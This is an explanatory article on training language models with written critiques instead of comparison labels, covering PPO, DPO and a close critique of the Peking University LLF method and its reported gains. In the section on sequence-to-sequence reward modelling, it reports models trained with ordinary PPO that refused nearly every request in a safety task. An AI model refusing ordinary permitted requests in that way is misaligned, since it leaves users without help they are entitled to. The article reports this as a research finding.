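# Training language models on written critiques instead of preference labels

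## Comparison labels and written critiques

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Predicting text well does not make a model helpful or safe, so developers train it further on judgements of its responses. The most common judgement is the comparison label, for which an annotator (a person or another model) reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. An annotator can also write language feedback, which explains what is wrong with a response and how to improve it. Language feedback takes longer to produce than a comparison label but contains more detail. Several research groups have trained language models on it since 2022. One of them, at Peking University, released a method called LLF (learning from language feedback) in December 2024 as part of Align-Anything, a project for aligning models that handle text, images,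 audio and video.

### How comparison labels train a model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a procedure that much later work kept. They took posts from Reddit, sampled summaries of each post from several sources, and paid people to pick the better summary in each pair. They published 64,832 of these comparisons.

The labels first train a reward model. This is a language model with an extra output layer that gives a single number, the scalar reward, for a post and a summary. A statistical formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects those numbers to the labels. If r1 and r2 are the rewards of two responses, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

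P(y1 preferred) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)) = sigmoid(r1 − r2)

where sigmoid(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose the rewards are 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the annotator picks the first response. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same answer, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the loss, −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l), as small as possible over all the labels, with r_w the reward of the winning response and r_l that of the losing one. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the response with the higher reward and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other, so a surprising label changes the reward model more than an expected one.

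The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes a summary and the reward model scores it. An algorithm named Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then changes the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The score applies to the summary as a whole, with no separate credit for any sentence or word. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

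R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and β is the strength of the penalty, set at 0.05 in the main runs. A summary that the policy has become ten times more likely to write loses about 0.12 points of reward. The penalty discourages the policy from settling on one kind of answer and keeps its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. PPO uses on-policy data, meaning that the summaries are sampled from the policy itself as it changes during training.

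In 61% of cases, annotators preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained with this procedure, to those written by the people who wrote the posts. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Any case for written feedback has to start from the fact that comparison labels, though crude, already work this well.

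In this kind of training, annotators make binary choices, and a reward model estimates a scalar reward from thousands of them. People often call this learning from scalar rewards, which obscures what the annotators contributed. Stiennon and colleagues also had annotators mark their confidence on a nine-point scale and gave them room on the labelling website to explain their decisions, but the training loss used only the identity of the winner. Some later developers also used the strength of the preference, though not the reasons for it. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes reward models, including those for Meta's Llama 2 chat models, whose loss contains a margin, so that a strongly preferred response has to outscore its rival by more than a slightly preferred one.

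A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and disagreement between annotators lowers the useful amount further. In the summary data, two annotators agreed on the better summary 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Training without a separate reward model

PPO needs a trained reward model and a steady supply of fresh responses, and it can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the policy on the labels directly. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), begins with a known result about the penalised objective above. The policy that best balances reward against penalty has the form

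π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it stood before preference training, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. Z(x) is too expensive to estimate in practice. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

and the two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, and the troublesome term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two responses under two models:

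loss = −log sigmoid( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write the preferred response, y_w. Multiplying it by β gives that response's implicit reward. The second logarithm does the same for the rejected response, y_l. The sigmoid turns the difference between the two rewards into the probability of the annotator's label, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small. With a larger β, the same change in the policy's probabilities changes the rewards more, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

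Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become about 55 times more likely to write the preferred response and about 400 times less likely to write the rejected one. The implicit rewards are then 0.4 and −0.6, the gap is 1.0, and the predicted probability of the label is 0.73, as in the earlier example. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the policy's current ranking is. The weight here is 0.27, but it would be 0.73 if the policy had ranked the pair the wrong way round by the same gap. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

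DPO matched or beat PPO in tests of sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists DPO's practical advantages as much simpler implementation and more stable training. DPO needs only pairs of responses with one marked as better, so anyone who can turn written feedback into such pairs can use the algorithm unchanged.

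### What a critique adds

Suppose two models summarise a student's post. The student writes that a scholarship application is due on Friday and one referee has stopped answering emails, and wonders whether to ask another teacher.

Summary A: "A referee for my scholarship hasn't replied. Should I ask another teacher?"

Summary B: "My scholarship application is due on Friday and one referee has gone quiet. Should I ask another teacher?"

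An annotator prefers B, since A omits the deadline. The table shows what the annotator could hand over for training.

| Form of feedback | In the example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison label | B is better than A. | Which response won |
| Critique | "Summary A leaves out the Friday deadline, which is why the student has to decide now." | The fault, and why it matters |
| Suggestion | "Mention that the application is due on Friday." | A change that would repair the fault |
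| Revision | "A referee for my scholarship hasn't replied and the application is due on Friday. Should I ask another teacher?" | A complete response for the model to imitate |

In language feedback, a critique covers what is good or bad in a response, and a suggestion covers how to improve it. The Peking University papers call a suggestion a "refinement", a word that other papers use for the rewritten response. Here, "revision" always means a response that a person or a model has rewritten based on feedback.

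The reward model has to infer from the label that the deadline mattered. B is also longer than A, mentions a day of the week and uses a more colloquial phrase, and any of these could explain the annotator's choice. Separating these explanations requires many more labels, on pairs in which the features vary independently. Length is a realistic concern because models trained by Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, and differences in length accounted for about a third of the advantage that their larger model had gained from human feedback over imitation alone. A single critique that names the deadline removes the ambiguity, provided that the model being trained can use it.

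A revision of summary A also helps because it differs from A in little besides the deadline, which makes a comparison between the two much easier to interpret than the original comparison between A and B. Without a critique, a revision doesn't show which of its changes mattered, but this is rarely a problem when the edits are small.

The example is typical of real feedback on summaries. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid experienced annotators to describe the most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 summaries. Of the comments, 77% were about missing information, 16% about factual accuracy and 5% about coherence. The comments averaged about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), half the length of the ideal summaries that the same annotators wrote.

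Like a comparison label, a scalar reward omits the reason for a judgment, even when a careful judge assigns it directly. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a correct but redundant response and a concise one full of typos. Both might receive 0.8. A model given only these scores cannot tell that the first response needs cutting and the second needs proofreading.

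### From words to weights

Neither the Bradley-Terry formula nor PPO can use a written comment directly, so researchers have had to find other ways to update a model's weights from written comments. Most of their methods follow one of five approaches.

- Fine-tune on revisions. In Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), Scheurer and colleagues have a model revise a response using human feedback and then train on the best revision. The prompt in their pilot, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), simply sets out the post, the summary and the feedback and asks for a better summary that incorporates the feedback.
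- Build preference pairs from revisions. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one, a pairing that Jiang and colleagues describe as natural for edited responses, and a reward model or DPO does the rest. LLF takes this route, with a feedback model (a model that writes language feedback) in place of a human commentator.
- Train the model to predict the feedback. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, add a training objective under which the model learns to write the critique that its own response received.
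- Condition the model on feedback. Luo and colleagues put the feedback in front of the instruction and train the model to produce the response that drew it. A user can later put praise in that position, for instance that the code is correct and efficient, to obtain the kind of response that earns such praise.
- Turn the critique back into a score. The reward model in *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project on models that handle images as well as text, writes a critique and then computes a scalar reward from the response and the critique together.

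Song and colleagues also use self-distillation, in which a model learns to answer without feedback the way it answers with feedback. This resembles fine-tuning on revisions, but in their version the model also learns from failed revisions.

Turning a critique back into a score has become a common design. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes "generative" reward models that write an assessment, then score one response or choose between two. The critique can make the score more accurate, and existing reinforcement learning software can use the score without being modified. However, *MM-RLHF* found that its human annotators' concise notes brought no significant improvement when used directly as training targets, and trained on expanded versions instead. *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses critiques from people to improve generative reward models.

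*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much they compress verbal feedback. Conditioning a model on feedback keeps the whole critique, while preference training keeps only which response was preferred. This ordering helps show what information reaches the model, but it does not rank the methods by results, because a model may ignore most of a critique and a well-chosen preference pair may convey the one point that mattered.

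### Efficiency and alignment

Sample efficiency means improvement per unit of data, and the choice of unit can reverse a conclusion about written feedback.

One written comment can convey more than one binary preference label, because it can state the same preference and give a reason for it. But comparing them one to one ignores the work of writing the comment.

The standard is harder to meet per annotator hour. Scheurer and colleagues timed their annotators, excluding times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes. A comparison took 61.5 seconds on average, a written comment 182.5 seconds and an ideal summary 195.5 seconds. Annotators could therefore produce about 59 comparisons or 20 comments in an hour, so a comment has to improve the model roughly three times as much as a label to be equally useful per hour. The timings also weaken a common argument, which Song and colleagues make too,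 that language feedback is more informative than a reward and takes less effort than a full demonstration. For these short summaries, writing a comment saved only 13 seconds over writing the ideal answer. The saving should grow with the length of the task, because a reviewer can find a fault in a long program much faster than anyone could rewrite it. The same people did all three tasks on each post, so familiarity with the post may have shortened some of the times.

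When methods are compared per rollout (one response that the model samples during training), the scarce resource is compute. Song and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually extracts a single bit from each rollout, which records whether the answer was right or wrong, or better or worse than another. If the model never solves a problem, every rollout gets the same failing mark, which doesn't show how to improve, whereas a critique can still identify the faulty step. Another model usually writes the critique in this setting, so the comparison doesn't need to count human time, but it must count the compute used to generate the critique and, often, a second attempt at the problem.

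Better alignment is separate from all of these. A method can reach a given score with fewer labels without making the model more honest, safer or closer to what people want. Song and colleagues tested models on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, which measure capability but give little evidence of how a model treats a user who asks for something harmful. If a model learns quickly from feedback, it will also learn an annotator's mistakes quickly. Tayal and colleagues concluded in 2026 that it was still unclear when verbal feedback improves sample efficiency or the quality of the resulting policy.

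## How the Peking University method turns critiques into training pairs

*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for models that work in several modalities, or kinds of input and output. The dataset contains both comparison labels and language feedback. The paper's method, LLF, uses the feedback to create new preference pairs and then trains on those pairs with DPO or PPO.

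### How annotators scored and criticised responses

The dataset, align-anything-200k, has 200,000 annotated items in eight subtasks. Each subtask pairs one type of input with one type of output, such as a text prompt answered with an image, or a question about a picture answered in text. Ji and colleagues took prompts from 24 existing datasets and had models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them to suit the modality, for instance by adding detail about how a video should unfold. They then gathered responses from 27 models.

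Annotators score each response from 0 to 3 on several dimensions and write a rationale for the score. Three dimensions apply to every modality: whether the response follows the prompt, whether it obeys logic and the laws of nature, and how much useful detail it contains. Others apply only to particular modalities, such as smooth transitions and natural movement for video. People and commercial models shared the scoring, with GPT-4o helping on text and images and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on audio and video. These scores support comparison labels, which record the better of two responses on each dimension and overall.

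The language feedback is a further layer on top of the labels. An annotator writes it for each response in four steps:

1. Decide which aspects of the response the critique should cover.
2. Write the critique, with the response's strengths and weaknesses.
3. Suggest how to improve the response.
4. Combine the critique and the suggestions into one coherent piece of guidance.

The project collected critiques in addition to comparison labels, so it paid for both kinds of annotation. Writing a critique probably took annotators less extra effort than it would have from scratch, because they had already done much of the thinking when they scored the response on five dimensions and justified each score.

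Both human annotators and commercial models wrote the feedback, but Ji and colleagues do not report how much came from each, so readers cannot work out how much the method gains per hour of human work. If GPT-4o wrote most of the comments, LLF is partly a way of passing GPT-4o's judgement on to smaller models. Ji and colleagues also found that commercial models agreed with people less often on tasks that involved more than text, so model-written comments are the least trustworthy on the images, sounds and videos the project was built for.

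### Four steps from comment to training

Ji and colleagues say they were inspired by Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own responses. LLF adds a feedback model trained on the annotators' comments.

In an invented example of the method, a user uploads a photograph of a dining table with four chairs, three plates and no candles, and asks, "Is this table ready for four guests?"

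The first step is to train the feedback model. Ji and colleagues take a copy of the model they want to improve and fine-tune it on triples from the dataset: a prompt x (here the photograph and the question), a response y and the feedback c that an annotator wrote. The loss for one triple is

loss = −log P(c | x, y)

where P(c | x, y) is the probability that the feedback model would write exactly that comment on that response. This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard objective for teaching a language model to reproduce a text. The probability of a comment is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each token. Suppose that another model had answered, "Yes, it is ready," and the annotator commented, "There are four chairs but only three plates. Tell the user that a plate is missing." If the feedback model gives the word "three" a probability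 of 0.05 at that point, the word adds 3.0 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the word adds only 0.22. Every word in the comment affects the feedback model's weights in this way.

In the second step, the model being trained answers the prompt. Suppose it writes, "Yes, the table is set for four, with plates, glasses and candles." The feedback model reads the prompt and this response, and writes, "There are only three plates, and there are no candles. Point out the missing plate and leave out the candles." The original model then answers again with the feedback added to its prompt, which produces the revision, y*. This time it writes, "Almost. There are four chairs but only three plates, so you need one more."

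Ji and colleagues write this operation as y* = M(x, c), where M is the model being trained, x is the prompt and c is the feedback. The model isn't given the first response, and in their more detailed description only the suggestion is added to the prompt. The model therefore writes a new answer with a hint, whereas in ILF it edits the original summary. The new answer can differ from the first in ways the feedback didn't cover, such as length, tone or content. Ji and colleagues see an advantage in this approach because the two responses often differ markedly on the issue the feedback was about, such as redundancy, and they expect a model to learn more easily from such pairs.

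The third step is to store the two responses as a preference pair, with the revision as preferred and the first attempt as rejected. Nobody compares the two, because the method assumes that feedback improves a response. Ji and colleagues describe no filter for cases in which it makes the response worse. If the feedback model had miscounted the plates and praised the first answer for its accuracy, the revision might have repeated the mistake with more confidence and still been stored as the preferred response. ILF partly protects against this by generating several revisions and selecting the best before training.

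In the fourth step, DPO or PPO trains the model on a large collection of these pairs. DPO uses the loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived, with y* as the preferred response, y as the rejected one and β set to 0.1. For the pair about the dining table, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.44 if training makes the revision 20 times more likely and the first answer 20 times less likely. The prompt in this loss is x, without the feedback, so the model learns to give without a hint the kind of answer that it first gave only with one. Users therefore don't need a feedback model. With PPO, the pairs are used to train the reward model.

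### What the words change

In the fourth step, the DPO loss contains the prompt, the revision and the first answer, but not the feedback. A different comment that produced the same revision would lead to the same update. The annotators' words appear in a loss in the first step, but that loss trains the feedback model, which is no longer needed once the pairs exist. In LLF, written feedback changes the model's training data but not its training objective.

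Turning a critique into a pair discards some of its information. The feedback on the dining table answer identified two faults, the missing plate and the imaginary candles, but the pair records only that one answer is better than the other. The model has to learn from many pairs that the difference was accuracy rather than the friendlier "Almost". LLF's pairs therefore still have the ambiguity of comparison labels, although they should be less ambiguous than most.

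Any gain over ordinary labels must then come from the pairs themselves. One possible source is the contrast between the two responses. Another is that both responses come from the model in training, so the rejected one shows a mistake that this model actually makes. The original comparison labels cover responses from 27 different models, whose mistakes may not be relevant to it. The pairs are on-policy only at the start, however, because DPO keeps using the same fixed set as the model changes. A third possible source is quantity, since a trained feedback model can comment on many new responses and so turn a limited number of human comments into a much larger training set. For their main comparison, Ji and colleagues generated only as many pairs as the baseline had comparison labels, and they report that training on the LLF pairs still gave better scores on every benchmark they tried.

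### One kind of feedback for every modality

Ji and colleagues' second argument for written feedback is that language can link preferences across modalities. People judge a video partly by its motion and a sound recording partly by its smoothness, and these qualities have no counterpart in a written answer. A comparison label merges all such qualities into one choice, but a critique can name the one that decided it, in any modality. The same kind of model can learn, with the same loss, to write "the dog's legs pass through each other" about a video and "the applause stops abruptly" about a recording. Ji and colleagues compare this with ImageBind, an earlier system that used images to link other kinds of data.

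As evidence, the Peking University team measured how often 10 annotators agreed when comparing 100 pairs of responses from each subtask, with and without language feedback.

| Subtask | Dimensions specific to it | Agreement without feedback | Agreement with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | Clarity | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Text and image to text | Clarity | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Text to image | Aesthetics | 63.2% | 69.2% |
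| Text and image to text and image | Clarity, aesthetics, match between text and image | 62.7% | 68.3% |
| Text and video to text | Clarity | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Text to video | Aesthetics, smooth transitions, coherent content, natural motion | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Text and audio to text | Clarity | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Text to audio | Aesthetics, steady sound | 58.7% | 64.3% |

When annotators only compare outputs, their agreement is more than 10 points lower outside pure text, and language feedback recovers about half of that loss. This fits the argument, since feedback helps least in the one subtask where people already agreed. But agreement is an imperfect measure of quality. If annotators read the same critique before choosing, some of the increase may come from people following the critique, which would raise agreement even if the critique was wrong.

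The claim that language unifies feedback also needs qualifying, because comparison labels have the same format in every modality too, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that DPO and PPO work equally well on all of them. The advantage of language must come from the detail it conveys, and some judgements, such as why a piece of music is dull, are hard to put into words. Ji and colleagues used separate models for images, audio and video because no open model handled every modality, so the experiments did not test whether learning to criticise pictures helps a model to criticise sounds. They applied LLF, which needs a model that can both read and write language, to five of the eight subtasks. The five did not include text to video or text to audio, the subtasks on which people agreed least.

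### An earlier reward model without written critiques

Three months before Align-Anything, several of the same researchers published another method that they described as language feedback. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked whether a reward model could give more detailed feedback without extra annotation. They used ordinary comparison labels and no written critiques.

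An ordinary reward model reads a prompt and a response and produces a number. This one produces another response. Zhou and colleagues train it with the loss

loss = −[ log P(y_w | x, y_l) + log P(y_w | x, y_w) ]

averaged over the labelled pairs, where x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. The first term is the "correction mapping": given the rejected response, the model should write the preferred one. The second is the "identity mapping": given the preferred response, it should copy it out unchanged. In one of their examples the reward model receives instructions for carjacking and writes instead that carjacking is a serious crime. In another, it receives a polite failure to find a businessman's home address and repeats it word for word.

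PPO needs numbers, so Zhou and colleagues convert the rewritten response into a score for each token. Imagine that the policy summarises a conversation as "Anna will meet Tom at noon on Monday." and the reward model rewrites this as "Anna will meet Tom at noon on Tuesday." For simplicity, count each word and the full stop as a token. The procedure has two parts:

1. Every token before the first disagreement scores +1. The seven words up to "on" all qualify.
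2. From the first disagreement onwards, the reward model receives the policy's text so far and predicts the next token. If the prediction differs from the policy's token, that token scores −1, and if it matches, the token scores 0. "Monday" therefore scores −1, and the full stop scores 0 as long as the reward model also expects the sentence to end there.

PPO can now discourage the word "Monday" specifically, whereas an ordinary reward model would have lowered the score of the whole summary. The identity mapping is important because there are many good ways to summarise a conversation, and a reward model that always rewrote its input would penalise a good summary just for its wording. The positive scores are also needed. When Zhou and colleagues used only the negative ones, their two models learned to write nothing in 68.5% and 86% of cases, since an empty response contains no wrong tokens.

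Zhou and colleagues call this signal language feedback because the reward model outputs text. That text is a predicted revision that doesn't explain what was wrong, and the policy receives only the values +1, 0 and −1. The method gets more information from comparison labels by using the full text of the preferred response. Its results support assigning credit token by token, but they have little bearing on whether written critiques are worth collecting.

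The experiments used two small open models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, on three tasks: summarising dialogues, with preference labels from GPT-4; answering potentially harmful questions, with labels from the group's own safety dataset; and summarising Reddit posts, with labels from people. The table covers the first two tasks, for which Zhou and colleagues also measured side effects. GPT-4 judged the trained model's responses against the initial model's.

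| Measure | Model | Initial model | PPO with an ordinary reward model | PPO with token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average summary length | Gemma-2B | 147 | 162 | 149 |
| | Llama2-7B | 147 | 164 | 145 |
| Summary win rate against initial model | Gemma-2B | – | 61% | 83% |
| | Llama2-7B | – | 54% | 81% |
| Safety win rate against initial model | Gemma-2B | – | 59% | 88% |
| | Llama2-7B | – | 60% | 81% |
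| Helpfulness score in the safety task | Gemma-2B | −3.45 | −9.57 | −4.14 |
| | Llama2-7B | −2.65 | −12.23 | −4.03 |

The preferred summary was the longer one in 61% of the training pairs. Ordinary PPO amplified this mild tendency, making summaries 10% to 12% longer than before, while training with token scores barely changed their length. In the safety task, models trained with ordinary PPO refused nearly everything, so their helpfulness fell sharply. Models trained with token scores became safer in GPT-4's evaluations and lost much less helpfulness.

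GPT-4's instructions somewhat favoured the new method. For summaries, GPT-4 had to choose the more concise of two similarly accurate responses, which penalises a model that has learned to write at length. For safety, it had to choose the response that was less harmful and gave more information about safety, and a bare refusal does badly on the second criterion. However, the length measurements do not depend on GPT-4, and the helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model, so the reduction in both side effects looks real.

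Zhou and colleagues also tried giving PPO only the sum of the token scores. Summaries stayed short, but the helpfulness scores in the safety task fell to −9.16 and −8.22, close to the ordinary result for the smaller model. Most of the protection against blanket refusals evidently came from identifying which tokens were at fault.

### Written critiques in the group's later data

After Align-Anything, the Peking group collected more critiques for *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of multi-turn conversations that mix text and images. It has 15,604 opening questions, about 52,600 conversations and 32,459 human preference annotations. Annotators rate individual turns and whole conversations on nine dimensions, again from 0 to 3. Their written feedback includes the reason for a score, a critique and a suggestion. Unlike in Align-Anything, people wrote all of this feedback.

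Chen and colleagues had reason to rely on people. They asked five commercial models to choose between pairs of turns or conversations that humans had already compared. Averaged over the dimensions, the models matched the human choice between 50% and 55% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Asking a model to state its reasons before choosing raised or lowered its average by at most 3.5 points. These conversations are harder to judge than a single answer, but the result is still a warning for any method that uses model-written critiques, because a model can write a plausible reason and still pick the wrong response.

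The written feedback in InterMT seems to have served mainly to improve the labels. Chen and colleagues say it raised agreement between annotators by 5 to 10 percentage points, but their detailed figures show smaller gains of 1.7, 4.4 and 4.6 points on the three dimensions where they give a comparison. Agreement without feedback was already above 80% on all nine dimensions, which left less room for improvement than in Align-Anything.

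Chen and colleagues trained judge models on the comparison labels to predict what a person would prefer. They used two versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. One compares two possible replies to the same conversation so far, and the other compares two whole conversations that began with the same question. Neither version uses the reasons, critiques or suggestions in the data, and Chen and colleagues did not use these to generate revisions, which LLF does. They report that their released judge agrees with people 75% of the time.

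## What the Peking University experiments show

Ji and colleagues tested LLF on five open models and seven benchmarks, and it beat training on comparison labels every time. They report an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary preference training, but this figure is misleading because several of the gains in the denominator are close to zero. The typical ratio in their results is about 2, and some of that advantage may come from which models wrote the training responses rather than from the written feedback.

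### Agreement between annotators

Language feedback raised agreement by 5 to 8 points outside plain text in the agreement study, the only one of these experiments where the outcome came from people's judgments. Ji and colleagues don't say whether the annotators wrote the feedback or read feedback already attached to the responses. Writing it would have made them look harder at each response, but reading the same comment may simply have led them to agree with it.

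Each agreement rate has a margin, which probably reflects variation between annotators. The margin shrank from 7.3 points to 3.4 for questions about images and from 7.7 to 2.1 for answers that mix text and images. Both explanations predict this. The researchers could test which is right by showing some annotators comments that favour the worse response. If those annotators agreed just as often, but on the wrong response, they would be following the comments. The 0.9-point gain on plain text could easily be chance, since the sample had only 100 pairs.

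### Scores on the benchmarks

In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained each model separately on comparison labels and on an equal number of LLF pairs, using the same settings. The last four columns show the change from the initial score, and higher is better throughout.

| Task and benchmark | Model | Initial score | DPO, labels | DPO, LLF | PPO, labels | PPO, LLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
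| Image questions, LLaVA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.03 | −1.83 | +7.33 | +2.64 | +8.73 |
| Image questions, LLaVA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 90.46 | +7.90 | +9.87 | +5.17 | +10.13 |
| Image questions, MIA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.15 | +3.15 | +4.17 | +9.79 | +11.44 |
| Image questions, MIA-Bench | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.34 | +0.38 | +5.09 | +6.23 | +9.92 |
| Text to image, ImageReward | Chameleon-7B | −0.80 | +0.15 | +0.34 | +0.28 | +0.36 |
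| Text to image, HPS v2 | Chameleon-7B | 25.19 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.52 |
| Mixed text and images, InterleavedBench | Chameleon-7B | 1.63 | +0.02 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.15 |
| Video questions, Video-ChatGPT | Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.01 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Audio questions, AIR-Bench | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 6.61 | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

LLF improved the model in all 18 cases, while comparison labels made it worse in three. This consistency is the best evidence for the method, but the cases involve only six combinations of model and task, so they are not 18 independent results. The table also has no margins of error, and some of the tests are small. LLaVA-Bench, for example, has 90 questions about 30 photographs. There, DPO with comparison labels lowered the smaller LLaVA model's score by 1.83 points and raised the larger one's by 7.90, a difference that is hard to explain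 without some noise or unsuitable training settings.

The gains are easiest to interpret on questions about images, where LLF scored on average 4.2 points higher than comparison labels with DPO and 4.1 points higher with PPO. On audio questions, its best result was a rise from 6.61 to 6.71, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

Ji and colleagues suggest that LLF works better on stronger models, because the larger LLaVA model improved more than the smaller one, as it did in three of four comparisons. But LLF's advantage over comparison labels was greater for the larger model only on MIA-Bench, and was greater for the smaller one on LLaVA-Bench. The results therefore don't show that stronger models benefit more from written feedback in particular.

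The appendix also compares the trained models with others available in 2024. After PPO with LLF, LLaVA-1.5-13B outscored Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and the much larger LLaVA-NeXT-110B on MIA-Bench, a test of whether a model follows several instructions at once. Its score rose by 9.92 points, but ordinary PPO alone raised it by 6.23.

### How 5.83 overstates the advantage

The headline figure is the gain from LLF divided by the gain from comparison labels. For video questions with DPO, the gains are 0.28 and 0.02, a ratio of 14. For the larger LLaVA model on MIA-Bench, they are 5.09 and 0.38, a ratio of 13.4. On LLaVA-Bench, the same model gained much more from LLF, 9.87 points, but the ratio is only 1.2 because it also gained 7.90 from comparison labels. A high ratio therefore often means that training on comparison labels achieved almost nothing.

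Ratios of small gains are also sensitive to rounding. The video scores have two decimal places, so the gain from comparison labels could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, and the ratio anywhere from about 9 to 28. In the PPO runs on video, Ji and colleagues used a learning rate 200 times smaller than for questions about images. This may explain why neither kind of data changed the video score much. The gains were only 0.04 and 0.01, but they still produce a ratio of 4.

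Neither the paper nor its appendix explains how 5.83 was calculated. A ratio also makes little sense in the three cases where comparison labels lowered the score. The ratios for the other 15 cases are as follows.

| Algorithm | Cases | Median ratio | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| PPO | 7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Both | 15 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The median is the better summary because two extreme values cannot dominate it. Leaving out the three cases where labels made the model worse is slightly unfair to LLF, which improved the model in all three. Counting them as very large ratios would raise the overall median from 2.0 to 2.8, which is still about half the published figure.

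### Fewer comments than labels

The claim that written feedback is more efficient rests on a separate experiment. Ji and colleagues trained feedback models on amounts of language feedback equal to 25%, 50% and 75% of the comparison labels. They then generated the same number of preference pairs with each feedback model and trained on those pairs with DPO. Even the smaller amounts of feedback gave better results than DPO on the comparison labels, and reducing the amount did not weaken LLF much. They conclude that collecting a smaller amount of language feedback is more effective than labelling many pairs.

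The advantage is large per label, since one comment did at least as much as four comparison labels, but much smaller per annotator hour. Scheurer and colleagues found that writing a comment on a text summary took about three times as long as making a comparison. Writing a quarter as many comments would therefore take 74% of the time needed for all the comparisons, and writing half as many would take 148%, so only the quarter-size set would save time. Even that saving disappears if the reported percentages refer to annotated pairs with a comment on each response, because the number of comments would double. Times for video or audio could differ a lot, as an annotator may spend most of the time watching or listening.

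Generating equal numbers of pairs was sensible because it prevents LLF from performing better just by having a larger training set. But LLF needs extra computation to train the feedback model and to generate a first answer, a comment and a revision for each pair, and the experiment does not account for this.

The design also lacks two useful comparisons. One is DPO on 25%, 50% and 75% of the comparison labels. Even the full set of labels produced little improvement on several benchmarks, so a quarter of them might have done about as well. If so, the experiment would provide little evidence about the value of labels relative to comments. The other is a version of LLF with no annotated feedback, in which the initial model comments on its own answers and DPO then trains on the resulting pairs. This comparison would test whether the results depend on the annotators' feedback at all, which is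 important to know if they barely depend on the amount.

### Replacing the feedback model

Ji and colleagues came close to this test in an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see how much it matters. Each initial model answered prompts that were not used in training. Either the trained feedback model or the initial model then commented on the answer, and the initial model tried again with the comment in its prompt. GPT-4o judged the answers about text and images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged those about audio and video. The table shows how often the judge preferred the second answer to the first.

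| Task | Initial model comments | Trained feedback model comments |
|---|---|---|
| Image questions | 44.8% | 57.8% |
| Audio questions | 47.5% | 64.5% |
| Video questions | 39.6% | 63.8% |
| Text to image | 33.4% | 56.9% |
| Mixed text and images | 41.8% | 67.2% |

The models' own comments usually made their answers worse, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain LLF's gains. Training on the annotated feedback clearly made the feedback models' comments more useful. But the ablation compares individual answers, not models trained with DPO or PPO on the two kinds of comment.

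LLF's training pairs are also likely to be noisy. LLF always stores the second answer as the preferred one, but on questions about images the judge preferred it only 57.8% of the time. If the training pairs resemble these, the judge would rate the second answer as worse or tied in about 42% of them. DPO can still work on such data when the correct pairs outnumber the wrong ones and change the model in a more consistent direction. Filtering out failed revisions might improve LLF with little extra work, although the judge makes mistakes too.

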